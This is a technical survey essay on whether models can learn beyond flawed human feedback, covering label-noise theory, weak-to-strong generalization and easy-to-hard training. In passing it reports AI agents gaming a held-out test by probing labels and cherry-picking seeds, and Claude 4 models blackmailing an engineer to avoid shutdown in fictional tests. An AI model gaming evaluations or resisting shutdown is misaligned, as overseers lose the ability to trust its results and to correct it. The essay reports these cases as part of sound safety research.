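Even if individual raters are often wrong, adding more of them can bring the majority's error rate as close to zero as desired. If 101 independent raters each judge a case correctly 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. More raters would move the 98% towards 100% and the 2% towards zero.

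A learner can benefit from this effect without collecting 101 verdicts on each case. Suppose every yes-or-no label has the same chance p of being wrong, whatever the case. A model with a true error rate of e then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

p + (1 − 2p) · e

When the probability p that a label is wrong is 40%, a model with true error rate e disagrees with the labels at a rate of 0.4 + 0.2e, so the model that agrees best with the labels also has the lowest true error. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity. The learner can ignore the noise and, with enough data, still find the right answer. When p is 60%, the rate of disagreement is 0.6 − 0.2e, so the model that agrees best with the labels is the one that is most often wrong.

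Labels that are wrong 60% of the time still contain information, since anyone who knew they were usually wrong could reverse them. Reversing labels does not help in a blind spot, where raters give the same labels whichever answer is true.

Real raters probably make both kinds of mistake, and their average accuracy does not show how common each kind is. Suppose each rater is right 72.5% of the time on four fifths of cases, but only 10% of the time on the other fifth, because of a common misconception. Their average accuracy is still 60%. A majority of 101 raters would be right on almost all of the ordinary cases and wrong on almost all of the others. Its accuracy would therefore be about 80%, and adding raters would not improve it.

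Gaikwad tried to derive a lower bound for raters who are unreliable on a known share α of hard cases. In one possible world, they prefer the better action with probability 1/2 + ε. In the other, the opposite action is better and they prefer the better one with probability 1/2 − ε. If acting on the wrong world's preferences costs γ, Gaikwad's bound on the loss after n comparisons is

(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ)

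where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small. The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", but this bound shrinks exponentially. With α at 5% and ε at 0.1, it is below 0.5% of γ after 1,000 comparisons.

Gaikwad's derivation also contradicts its own set-up. If action A is better and raters choose the better action 60% of the time, they choose A 60% of the time. If B is better and they choose it 40% of the time, they also choose A 60% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the two-point argument applies, and if the stakes are equal, a loss of γ/2 remains however many labels the learner collects. But the calculation treats the worlds as distinguishable. The proposed remedy, an oracle that flags the hard cases so that the learner can collect more labels there, has the same problem, because raters would still choose A 60% of the time on the flagged cases in both worlds.

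### A chess model that beat its teachers

Averaging out errors can make a model better than any of the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site. Three models learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. None was given the ratings or rewarded for winning.

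At a sampling temperature of 1, a model plays each move about as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability. At that setting, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates these players exactly also finds the best move only 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour the most common move, and so acts as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting exact imitation can't beat the best player, because its expected reward is an average of the players' rewards.

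The vote fails if many players make the same mistake. If half of them make it, the low-temperature model makes it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in this dataset were less varied than those in the two datasets from weaker players. This fits the explanation, though less variety could also mean that stronger players agree on good moves.

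Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. In their experiment, the best move was already common in the data, so the model only had to stop playing the others.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used invented facts so that a model could not know them from earlier training. They simulated 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, with independent errors. A model trained on the experts' writing was over 80% accurate. A correct answer from 20 experts can easily win a vote if the other 80 disagree with one another.

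Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who are not experts often share misconceptions, which makes a simple vote unreliable. A model can still do better than any single source if people write mostly about what they know. For two sources a and b, their condition is that, on average over questions,

(quality of a − quality of b) · (share of data from a − share of data from b) > 0

Most people may be wrong about whether two medicines are safe together. A model can still learn the right answer if pharmacists supply most of the judgements on such questions, but on a random panel the other members would outvote them. A model can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone, much as a reward model can score a new combination of familiar features.

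These results show that a model can sometimes surpass the best person who trained it. Its limit is the information in all the judgements combined, which can be far more than any one rater knows. Combining judgements does not help where every rater has the same blind spot.

### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes the much broader claim, in its "Human-Bounded Intelligence" theorem, that a model trained under human-dominated supervision always keeps some excess error, regardless of its size or how much data it has.

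Let R_H(f) measure how badly a model f fits the human labels, and R*(f) how badly it does by the true standard. The proof of the theorem relies on two main assumptions, along with some technical conditions. One is that training eventually finds a model that fits the human labels as well as possible. The other is that every such model is worse than the truly best model by at least some amount γ_H > 0. The conclusion is

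long-run excess true error ≥ γ_H > 0

This is true, but it is nearly the same as the second assumption. If all the models that fit the labels best are worse than the best possible model, then so is whichever one the learner finds. It is harder to say when human labels have this property. Rodriguez Dominguez says they do whenever human supervision loses information about the truth, but random noise is a counterexample. Labels that are wrong at random 40% of the time lose most of the information about their cases, yet the model that fits them best is still the best possible model.

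The paper also assumes that all information about the truth reaches the learner through humans, which excludes test results, measurements and prior knowledge from any other source. The proof never uses this assumption. A learner with excellent information from elsewhere would have the same excess error if it still chose the model that best fits the human labels. The theorem therefore describes the effect of this training objective, and does not establish how much a learner could infer from human judgements.

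Rodriguez Dominguez presents six versions of the result, each from a different branch of mathematics. The information theory version compares the information in a human verdict with the information needed for accurate answers. If two answers are equally likely and verdicts are wrong 40% of the time, one verdict contains about 0.03 bits, and its formula gives a minimum error rate of 40%. But a majority of 101 such verdicts is wrong only about 2% of the time. The formula counts the information in only one verdict, although the theorem is supposed to hold as the amount of data grows without limit.

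The causal version is more convincing because it assumes a real blind spot. If one of the two possible answers is right in a proportion p of the cases in the blind spot, and the learner has no other way to tell those cases apart, its error rate on them can't be lower than the smaller of p and 1 − p. If the blind spot contains 30% of all cases, the minimum overall error rate is 15% when both answers are equally common and 3% when one of them is right nine times out of ten. This is the two-point floor applied to average error instead of worst-case error.

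Theorem 7, the RLHF version, appears to be false as stated. It assumes the raters' utility is the true utility plus a bias, U_H = U* + B, and concludes that the policy with the highest U_H must have a lower true utility than the best policy whenever the bias differs between policies. Suppose raters exaggerate quality by half, so that B = U*/2. Answers worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 are then rated 1.5, 0.9 and 0.15. The bias differs between them, but the best answer is still rated highest, so the loss is zero.

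The error is in a step that Rodriguez Dominguez justifies "by symmetry". If the policy that raters like best is also truly best, the bias must favour it at least as much as any other truly best policy. The proof then treats the bias as equal for all policies, which does not follow. A bias causes a loss only if it favours some worse answer strongly enough to outweigh that answer's disadvantage. Not every bias does this, though it happened in the earlier example where raters overrated a plausible but wrong answer.

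The experiments don't rescue the general claim. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset and tested them on 300 others:

| Reward model | Human labels only | Best combination with another model's scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. A reward model that is right 40% of the time could score 60% by reversing its choices, so it does have information about which answer is right. Results this far below chance suggest a fault in the experiment, such as labels in the wrong order. Training on up to 16,000 pairs raised accuracy, but never above 46% with human labels alone. Like any test on human choices, this one cannot detect the raters' own mistakes.

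In another experiment, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% as more weight went to an added signal, a comparison with the known correct answer. This confirms that an answer key helps, but it does not show that human feedback has a permanent limit.

### The Alignment Bottleneck

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, starts from the idea that a person can communicate only a limited amount in one judgement. The person wants one of M possible things, and the learner must work out which. In the simplest version, a correct choice costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

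average error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

where I is the number of bits of information that the feedback provides about the target. With 1,024 equally likely targets, log₂ M is 10. If a judgement provides one bit, the floor is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The same formula implies that an error of 10% requires at least eight bits.

According to Cao, this floor doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more labels alone can't lower it. That claim depends on what the learner observes. In Cao's definition of the task, the learner receives the context and a single piece of feedback before it chooses. A later lemma includes a dataset of m judgements, but each comes with a newly drawn target. The floor stays at 0.8 because the learner never receives a second judgement about the same target.

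If the target is fixed, and independent judgements about it provide one bit each, the total information can grow to n bits after n judgements. The bound becomes 1 − (n + 1)/10 and vanishes after nine. In the easiest case, where raters reliably answer well-chosen yes-or-no questions, each answer halves the number of possible targets:

| Judgements about one fixed target | Lower bound from the formula | Lowest possible error |
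|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The formula is a loose bound, since nine answers still leave two possible targets. After ten answers, the learner knows the target exactly. Noisy raters only slow the learning. If each answer is right 60% of the time, it provides at most about 0.03 bits, and the bound falls to zero after about 310 answers.

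Cao's version fits some situations. A user with an unusual wish who gives one short instruction and never comments again may not provide enough information for any model to know what they want. Labels from other users may show which wishes are common, but not which one this user has. But the proof also assumes that the context contains no information about which target is right, so the bound does not apply to a target that the model could work out from its input. For example, whether a program has a security hole depends on its code, which the model can read.

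Preference training usually aims at something more stable, such as a standard for good code that applies to thousands of programs. Judgements about different programs then all add information about the same standard, so comparing one verdict with 1,024 possible targets is misleading. The time each judgement takes still matters when human time is scarce.

Cao's bound becomes permanent if new judgements keep repeating the same information. Suppose raters can tell only which half of the list of 1,024 contains the target. A thousand judgements then provide at most one bit in total, so the floor stays at 0.8 even for a fixed target. More information per judgement lets a model learn faster, but how much it can learn depends on the information in all possible judgements together.

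### Which limits bind, and how an added signal lowers them

Therefore, only the bounds that assume a blind spot, or a new target for every judgement, still hold with unlimited labels. Random mistakes do not create a permanent limit if correct verdicts are more common than wrong ones. Poor coverage does not create one either if the developer can keep collecting informative comparisons, since Kim and colleagues' lower bound for poorly covered problems shrinks as the data grows. In a blind spot, the two-point floor applies to any learner with no other source of information. None of these papers measures how large human raters' blind spots are on difficult work, so their theorems show that a floor can exist but not how high it is in practice.

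Anything that helps distinguish the two targets lowers the floor. Anahtarci's general theorem covers this case as well:

max(error against f₁, error against f₂) ≥ (D/2) · (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the learner observes under the two targets. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if the learner can always tell the targets apart.

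Suppose the two standards for acceptable programs again disagree about 30% of cases, and the developer adds a signal that identifies the right standard 80% of the time, whichever one it is. TV is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the floor falls from 15% to 6%. A learner can reach this floor by trusting the signal, since it will choose the wrong standard 20% of the time and then err on 30% of cases. With three such independent signals, the floor is about 3.1%, and with eleven it is about 0.35%. A second panel of raters with the same blind spot leaves TV at zero and the floor at 15%. Software tests and other practical checks help to the extent that their results depend on which standard is right in cases where the raters' verdicts do not.

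A fall in a lower bound does not prove that the achievable error falls, because the old bound may have been loose. Anahtarci resolves this with an exact formula for the lowest worst-case error any learner can achieve. This error is D/2 when the observations have the same distribution under both targets, and smaller whenever the distributions differ.

Rodriguez Dominguez gives a related result in terms of information. If an added signal A provides information about the truth Y that the human signal H does not, the total is

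I(Y; H, A) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; A | H)

The last term is the new information. When it is positive, the information-theoretic floor falls or stays the same, and when the two signals together determine the truth, the floor is zero. But this result compares lower bounds, and the average error may not improve. Suppose a learner already knows that one answer is right 90% of the time, then receives a signal that is right 60% of the time. The signal is informative, but even when it points to the other answer, the first answer is still six times as likely to be right, so the best decision never changes and the error stays at 10%. Several independent signals of this kind could change the decision.

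How many cases a new signal settles also depends on what was unknown. One reliable answer about which of two standards applies to all programs settles every disputed case. But if each program may have its own hidden fault, testing one program settles only that program, unless the model can learn from the result what such faults look like elsewhere.

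## Experiments in which weak supervisors train stronger models

A model's prior knowledge can loosen the limits on what it learns from human judgements. A model trained on much of the world's code may already represent the difference between sound and faulty programs, in which case a mediocre judge's labels might be enough to make it act on that difference. Only experiments can show how often this works, but people can't score a model on questions they can't answer. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI got round this by using a small model in place of the human rater and a much larger model in place of the superhuman model.

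### A small model in the rater's place

For each task, the researchers trained a small model on half of a dataset with correct labels. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its performance as a ceiling for the student's. All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

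They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A smaller test in the same paper used image recognition. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. A classifier built on a newer model, DINO, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%, on a scale where 0% means matching AlexNet and 100% means matching the classifier trained on correct labels.

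PGR can be high even when the weak labels added little. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that a large model may beat the weak supervisor before training on any labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the large model scores 75% with no task training and 76% after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is 80%, but the labels added only one point, which is 20% of the possible gain over the large model's starting score.

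### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks converted to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. When GPT-4 learned from the labels of a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and the performance of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The share recovered rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student.

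In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. This is worrying because human raters stay much the same while the models they supervise improve. Training on weak labels even made some large students worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

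The researchers got better results on the puzzles when they added intermediate models between the smallest model and the largest. The smallest model labelled puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next size up. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student. The same approach brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

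Reward modelling is the task closest to human feedback, and it had the worst results. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. They recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more if they were first trained to predict the text of the responses, without seeing which ones people preferred. They reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

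The "correct" labels in this task were human choices. A student with a PGR of 100% would match a reward model trained on those choices, so the experiment could not show a student judging responses better than people do. It also measured accuracy only on a fixed set of comparisons. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, and they left open how accurate the models would remain if training pushed a policy towards responses they overrate.

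### Learning from labels without copying their mistakes

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake and have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end.

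Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This may be because a small model's mistakes follow no pattern that a large model can easily learn. In tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate, which fits this explanation.

The researchers' most successful method on language tasks was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. Its target for each question is

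target = (1 − α) · (supervisor's probability of "yes") + α · (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80%, but the student's own prediction rounds to "no". The target probability of "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student further towards "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it was slightly worse than ordinary training. The method also relied on outside knowledge, because the rounding rule assumed that half the correct answers were "yes". This assumption made little difference on most tasks but helped a great deal on a few.

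Later methods also try to limit the influence of bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can answer, and used the model's own answers to those questions in place of the weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combined several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one it was. *Trust Functions* (2026) used the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether each label was correct, then trained the student only on labels that were likely to be right. Developers can't read a human rater's activations, so they would need a substitute, such as the rater's stated confidence.

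All these methods work only if the student already has relevant knowledge. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports one test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models.

### Why human supervision may work less well

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. Both probably make its results too optimistic.

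"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiments and human supervision "imitation saliency". A model trained on human text could easily learn to predict its raters' judgments, including their mistakes, as the human-imitating reporter does in the diamond example. GPT-4 had no comparable knowledge of a small model's errors, so those errors were harder to copy. A model trained on human ratings may therefore recover less of the performance gap than GPT-4 did when trained on GPT-2's labels.

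The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the experimental tasks well, probably including simple science questions with their answers and chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher. The weak labels only had to bring out behaviour already shown in that text. But no human text shows how to do something that no person can do, so a superhuman model would have to learn such abilities in other ways, for example through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect these abilities to be harder to bring out with weak labels.

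The image experiment partly tested this second concern. DINO was pretrained on images without labels, so that data included no examples of people classifying pictures. The larger version still recovered 41.5% of the gap and a smaller version about 58%, which suggests that leakage is not the whole explanation. However, the task was to sort pictures into categories that people chose and can recognise, so the experiment provides little evidence about abilities for which people have no categories.

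In one respect, though, the experiments may be harder than the real case. The largest student used millions of times as much computing power as the smallest supervisor, while a model that has only just overtaken its raters may be much closer to them in ability. The chess results were considerably better when the gap was small. But a small gap helps only if developers can supervise each new model with one they already have good reason to trust.

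### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The student had to judge which of two chat responses was better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. The researchers used the chat task for the search and held back the other two to test whether the resulting methods worked on other tasks.

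Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached a PGR of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, including one that had a PGR of 0.78. Before any training, this method prompts the strong model to pick the better response, using several wordings and showing the responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable each weak label is from the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's confidence, how stable the strong model's answers are, and whether the two models' answers match. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's answers with the weak label, and trains the student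 on the result. It then repeats the estimate twice with the student's own predictions.

Suppose the strong model assigns an 80% probability to response A being better, but the weak supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on cases like this, the odds in favour of A are (0.8 × 0.4) to (0.2 × 0.6), which makes A about 73% likely to be better. The student therefore learns to prefer A despite the label. It would learn to prefer B only if the supervisor were right more than 80% of the time. When the supervisor is unreliable, the training target is almost entirely the strong model's own estimate.

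Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, depends even more on the strong model. Without using any labels, it searches inside the model for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. The weak labels then determine which end of that direction means "better", influence which examples the student trains on, and serve as its targets in a short first round of training. After that, the method trains the student, again without labels, to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two responses are swapped.

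This is a sensible way to use a model that already judges well. But testing for confidence and consistency does not show whether the model recognises the better response or the one people would prefer. A model that reliably preferred plausible but wrong answers would also pass both tests. A high PGR on chat responses cannot rule this out, because there the better response is usually also the one people prefer.

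Another reason for caution is that the agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so the supposedly held-out labels guided the whole search. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept whichever did best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose or fell. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. Still, the agents' 800 hours of search relied on known answers, so the same kind of search would be impossible on a task where nobody has them.

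The transfer tests are more informative, because the researchers could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on judgements the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and comparisons of how helpful chat responses were. The best version improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. (In the announcement, this is described as the agents' most effective method, but others had a higher PGR in Wen and colleagues' technical account.) The model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they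 asked for its preferences in the wrong way, because it could answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. So far, the evidence for a nearly complete recovery comes from two small models.

### Correct labels for easier problems

Weak-to-strong experiments use labels that cover hard questions but are often wrong. Developers could instead have people label only the cases they can judge reliably. These labels would be correct but would leave out harder cases, and developers would have to hope that the model extends what it learns to them.

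Hase and colleagues tested this with open models of up to 70 billion parameters on science questions, school mathematics and trivia. They compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, always testing on hard ones:

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

Easy examples usually gave models between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave, even though the models saw only about ten examples in a prompt or 160 in training. Easy data could be the better choice when people label hard questions less accurately. In one test on high-school and college science, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong worked as well as training on hard questions with 20% wrong. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the improvement and third-grade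 examples gave 57%.

Hase and colleagues conclude that example questions bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this hardly depends on how difficult the examples are. Ten third-grade questions, for instance, can't teach a model college physics. They acknowledge that they could test only questions whose answers people know, and that the models may have seen some of those questions in pretraining.

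Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied both models that produce answers and models that judge them. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and trained reward models on levels 1 to 3. The reward models then chose among candidate solutions to problems of all levels. This improved on a simple majority vote, especially on the harder problems. A reward model with 7 billion parameters could improve the answers of a model with 34 billion. Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize to harder problems better than the models that produce solutions do.

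They then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. This table gives the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt:

| Source of the reward model's step labels | Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | Imitation only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| People | With reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Automatic method | Imitation only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
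| Automatic method | With reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The final 34.0% slightly exceeded the previous best of 33.0%, which came from a model trained on problems of all levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, the gains of 2.7 and 1.1 points amount to about seven and three extra problems out of roughly 260. The results support using reward models to select among answers to harder problems, but they are only weak evidence that training a model against a reward model makes it much better at those problems.

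The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues showed a similar limit. Training models on easy puzzles with correct answers raised their average score, and often helped on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than models without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the more optimistic findings. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, split each dataset into ten difficulty levels, and trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. Training mostly helped on neighbouring levels. As the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew, accuracy fell, sometimes below the model's accuracy before this training.

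The two groups disagree partly because they measure improvement differently. Suppose a model scores 60% without training, 62% after training on hard questions and 61.8% after training on easy ones. By Hase and colleagues' measure, training on easy questions achieves 90% of the gain from training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues would see a gain of less than two points. The groups also define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often not the ones that models get wrong. Their ranking is better for studying how models learn, but human feedback depends on what people can label reliably, and the human measures that Hase and colleagues mostly used are closer to that.

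The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate answers, with fewer than 150 examples per level in four of the six datasets. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested several methods on planning problems and found that training on small problems helped with larger ones for every method except plain imitation. Reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative. Models may therefore be able to solve harder problems of a familiar kind but not equally hard problems in an unfamiliar form.

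*MetaLint* (2025), a study of code review, suggests that telling the model which standard to apply also helps. The researchers trained models on coding rules that a program can check, then tested them on harder rules that require judgement. The models improved when each training example included a description of the rule. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with a general request to find problems in place of the descriptions, detected none of the harder violations when the scoring required it to identify the right kind of problem.

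### Alignment training in unfamiliar situations

Similar questions arise when training aims to change a model's behaviour rather than its accuracy. In fictional tests by Anthropic, its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests put the models in charge of tasks with tools such as email. Raters would easily have recognised blackmail as wrong, so the problem was the range of situations covered in training rather than the raters' judgement.

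Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation like those in the tests and resisted it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data to about 1%.

Training on a much smaller set of examples that looked quite different from the tests produced the same improvement. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice without using any tools. The set contained 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the near-copies of the tests. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, where training on near-copies had made little difference.

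The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewrite, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. Another approach used no example conversations. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

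These results are good evidence that well-chosen data can influence behaviour in situations very unlike the data. How closely an example resembled the test was a poor guide to how much it helped, a result that would be hard to predict from a ratio of probabilities. But people can easily judge whether an AI should blackmail someone, and the tests cover a limited set of such cases. The study does not address work whose faults people would miss. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward.

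### Experiments with people as supervisors

Very few experiments have had people supervise a model that outperforms them. The weak supervisors in all the weak-to-strong studies described here were models. People did label the solution steps in one of Sun and colleagues' datasets, but training used only the labels for easier problems, and the resulting models solved few of the hard ones. Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade children label data for the strongest models, to check whether human errors lead to different results from a small model's errors.

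Two experiments discussed earlier come closest to testing whether people can train models more capable than themselves, but neither is a good test. In one, chess models surpassed the weak players they learned from but remained far weaker than good human players. The other is the 2024 study of misled evaluators, in which the reading model lacked most of the text it was asked about.

Scoring is the main obstacle, since someone has to know the right answers. Researchers can solve this by having non-experts label the training data and using experts' answers only for the final test. That would test imitation saliency directly, because today's models have seen a great deal of human error in their pretraining text. Pretraining leakage would remain, since the same text includes what the experts know. To remove it, researchers would need problems that no person has solved but whose answers a program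 can check, as with formal proofs. People would label the model's attempts for training, and the program's verdicts would be used only for scoring.

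## When theory says a student can beat its teacher

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, models trained to copy flawed labels were often more accurate than those labels. Since 2024, theorists have proved that this can happen in models simple enough to analyse completely. They call the weak supervisor the teacher and the model trained on its labels the student. Their proofs describe several ways a student can avoid its teacher's mistakes, and all of them assume something about how the truth differs from those mistakes.

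### Mistakes that the student cannot fit

Suppose a teacher gives higher marks to essays typed in a certain font. A student that receives only the text can't copy this habit. If the font is unrelated to anything in the text, the student gets closest to the teacher's marks by reproducing the rest of the teacher's marking without the habit.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into an inequality. They measure the distance between two sets of answers by their average squared difference. The student has a fixed set of features from earlier training, and it learns the combination of them that comes closest to the teacher's labels. Then

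student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. Charikar and colleagues call this disagreement the misfit.

The inequality requires that the student be able to learn the true answers. It also requires the set of functions the student can learn to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when the functions are weighted sums of fixed features.

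The proof is geometric, with each possible set of answers represented as a point in space. The student's options form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, with the truth inside it and the teacher usually outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth met at less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. Convexity keeps that step inside the region, so the student would not have been at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality.

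A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but it corresponds to a gain in accuracy only if the student can represent the true function. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with worse features became the student, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. When they pretrained both networks on very little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, so the roles reversed without a swap.

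If the student can only get within a distance ε of the truth, the bound has an extra term of the order of √ε. For an ε of 0.01, that term is of the order of 0.1, which could cancel the gain in the example. In tests on one set of molecular data, the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative for several teachers. An error can't be negative, so the extra terms mattered there. Still, the measured gain was close to the misfit in most of the experiments.

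*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. Under similar assumptions, the student's cross-entropy (the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities) is lower than the teacher's by at least KL(student ‖ teacher). This guarantee requires training the student to minimize that same divergence, so it doesn't cover ordinary training on a teacher's labels, which minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also links the gain to misfit when the student comes close to an average over possible teachers. It doesn't assume a convex set of options.

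### Correct labels that spread to similar cases

A large language model can fit almost any set of labels if trained long enough, so a limited set of options describes it poorly. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) start instead from a good model's tendency to treat similar cases alike.

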